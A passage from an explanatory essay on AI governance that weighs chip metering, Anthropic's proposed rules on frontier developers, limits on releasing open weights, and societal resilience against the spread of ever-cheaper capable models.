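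Location tracking requires less of the chip. Barnett wants new AI chips to work only if their location can be verified. This would help against smuggling, and it would make cheaper chips less of a problem because officials could track them after the sale. But it can't detect better algorithms, and it wouldn't affect someone who runs a downloaded model on an old card.

The main weakness of metering is that hardware already sold would lack it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in total. Meanwhile, better algorithms would make the old chips more useful. In 2023, a developer needed about 27,000 A100s for three months to train a model of GPT-4's size. If algorithms improve threefold a year, training an equally capable model in the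 same time would take about 64 A100s after five and a half years, and about four after eight.

Supporters can answer that chips wear out and that new ones soon make up most of the world's computing power. This answer works well for monitoring the frontier but not for controlling a fixed dangerous ability because, as Scher and colleagues point out, that risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They therefore want governments to find and move the old chips. Without that effort, built-in mechanisms will probably arrive too late to prevent small groups from training a model like GPT-4, but in time to help monitor the largest clusters of the 2030s.

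### Rules on developers

Rules can apply to companies regardless of the hardware they use. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that the government block or withdraw models that fail safety tests. Anthropic (2026) published a framework for such a law the same month. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Quartz (2026) reported the same thresholds.

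*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November, proposing five principles for legislation but rejecting a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the principles. Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could stop a release or even a training run. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees. The law would also make companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model.

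These duties fall on organisations with a lot of money, so cheaper chips don't bring hobbyists or universities under them. But they also leave out developers with moderate budgets. At 2024 prices, a company with little revenue and a research budget just under $1 billion could spend a tenth of that budget on one training run of 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and stay outside Anthropic's framework.

Better algorithms create another gap. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so training it would not bring a developer under the framework, however rich the developer was. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act already defines frontier models by what they can do, according to the law firm King & Spalding. It would give federal agencies access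 to the models, but not the power to block a release. A definition like this can cover a dangerous model however little compute it took to train. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it, and officials can't test models from developers they don't know about.

If chips deliver 49 percent more computing per dollar each year and algorithms improve threefold annually, a model as capable as one that costs $500 million today will cost less than $10 million in under three years. Companies that no spending test covers could then train it. Developer rules will still apply to the newest and most capable models for as long as those models stay expensive to train.

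In response to Amodei's first essay on pacing, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company does gain if the law holds everyone in place. But the framework exempts small competitors and puts most of the burden on companies like Anthropic. Amodei also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since a single company that defects can endanger the public. Anthropic's conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to write the details, but it doesn't show that the principles are wrong.

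Those details are mostly missing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a similar proposal from OpenAI for the same reason: it spelled out how federal law would override state law but left the thresholds, measurements and assessors largely undefined. Congress has begun to address who the assessors would be with the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill that would license outside bodies to assess "very large" developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, approves of Amodei's wish to leave states free to pass stricter laws but calls Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfavorable reception outside the company.

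Amodei's plan also keeps the hardware controls. An American law can't put evaluators inside a Chinese company, so Amodei would combine such a law with strict export controls on chips and manufacturing equipment, and would stop Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad. Rules on developers therefore replace hardware controls only in the countries that adopt those rules.

### Limits on releasing weights

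A government could also restrict which models companies publish without restricting which ones they train. This is the only proposal aimed directly at released models. The restriction has to apply before release, because a government can't recall a file once people have downloaded it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a gigabit internet connection.

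A ban on open-weight releases in one country would currently achieve little. The best open-weight model in early December 2026 was Chinese, so it would still have been available if only the United States had banned such releases. If only China had banned them, the best open-weight model would have been American, and about three months further behind closed models. Only an agreement covering both countries could delay access for much longer, and the delay would last only until a developer elsewhere caught up or someone stole the weights of a closed model. By then, better algorithms might also let a small developer train an equivalent model from scratch.

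Open models also have benefits that a ban would remove. Researchers can study the models, and users can run them privately without depending on a few companies. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), a blog post by a software engineer, proposes the opposite law, which would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold thinks this would slow the race. It might, since investors would pay less for a model that competitors could copy on the first day, but it would also leave defenders no time to prepare.

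Regulators could answer part of the objection by blocking only models that fail tests for specific dangers, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Most open models would then stay legal. When designing the tests, regulators would have to assume that users will remove a model's safeguards and train it further, so a model that passes at release may fail a month later. The treaty draft would allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on older models, thousands of times more than the Stanford team used to improve s1-32B.

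### Building defences during the lead

Some proposals address how to live with capable models if they spread whatever governments do. Pilz and colleagues would use the lead of the largest developers, who usually discover dangerous abilities first. Those developers could warn the government and help build defences before others catch up. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) instead expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want society to become more resilient regardless of who is ahead. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They also want institutions to change faster, since new technology helps defenders little if a hospital or regulator takes years to adopt it.

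The approach proposed by Pilz and colleagues works only if large developers keep a lead and find dangers in time. It therefore depends on compute rules, or at least on laws that require those developers to test their models. The plan from Kapoor and colleagues doesn't require anyone to have a lead, but it is less specific about what to do first. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

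Defences hold up better than the other proposals against all three changes. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that has been fixed, whether they use a gaming card or a data centre, and whether they trained their model or downloaded it. But attackers keep getting better models too, so defenders have to keep looking for new weaknesses.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper than any defence against them. Biological weapons may be one example. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, attackers could have the advantage for a while. Open-weight models lag only briefly behind the leading models in cyberattacks, which supports this worry. With so short a lag, a hospital that needs five years to replace its old equipment has to begin more than four years before the dangerous ability first appears, when nobody can be sure that it will.

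For that reason, the most useful defences are those that make sense even if a forecast is wrong. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production, for example, would also help against natural epidemics. The introduction to an essay by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, mentions better security around biology laboratories as one thing that slower AI development would allow time for. Money may no longer be the main obstacle. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". But that money still has to be turned into working defences, and much of the work falls to hospitals, utilities and local governments that are slow to change even when someone else pays.
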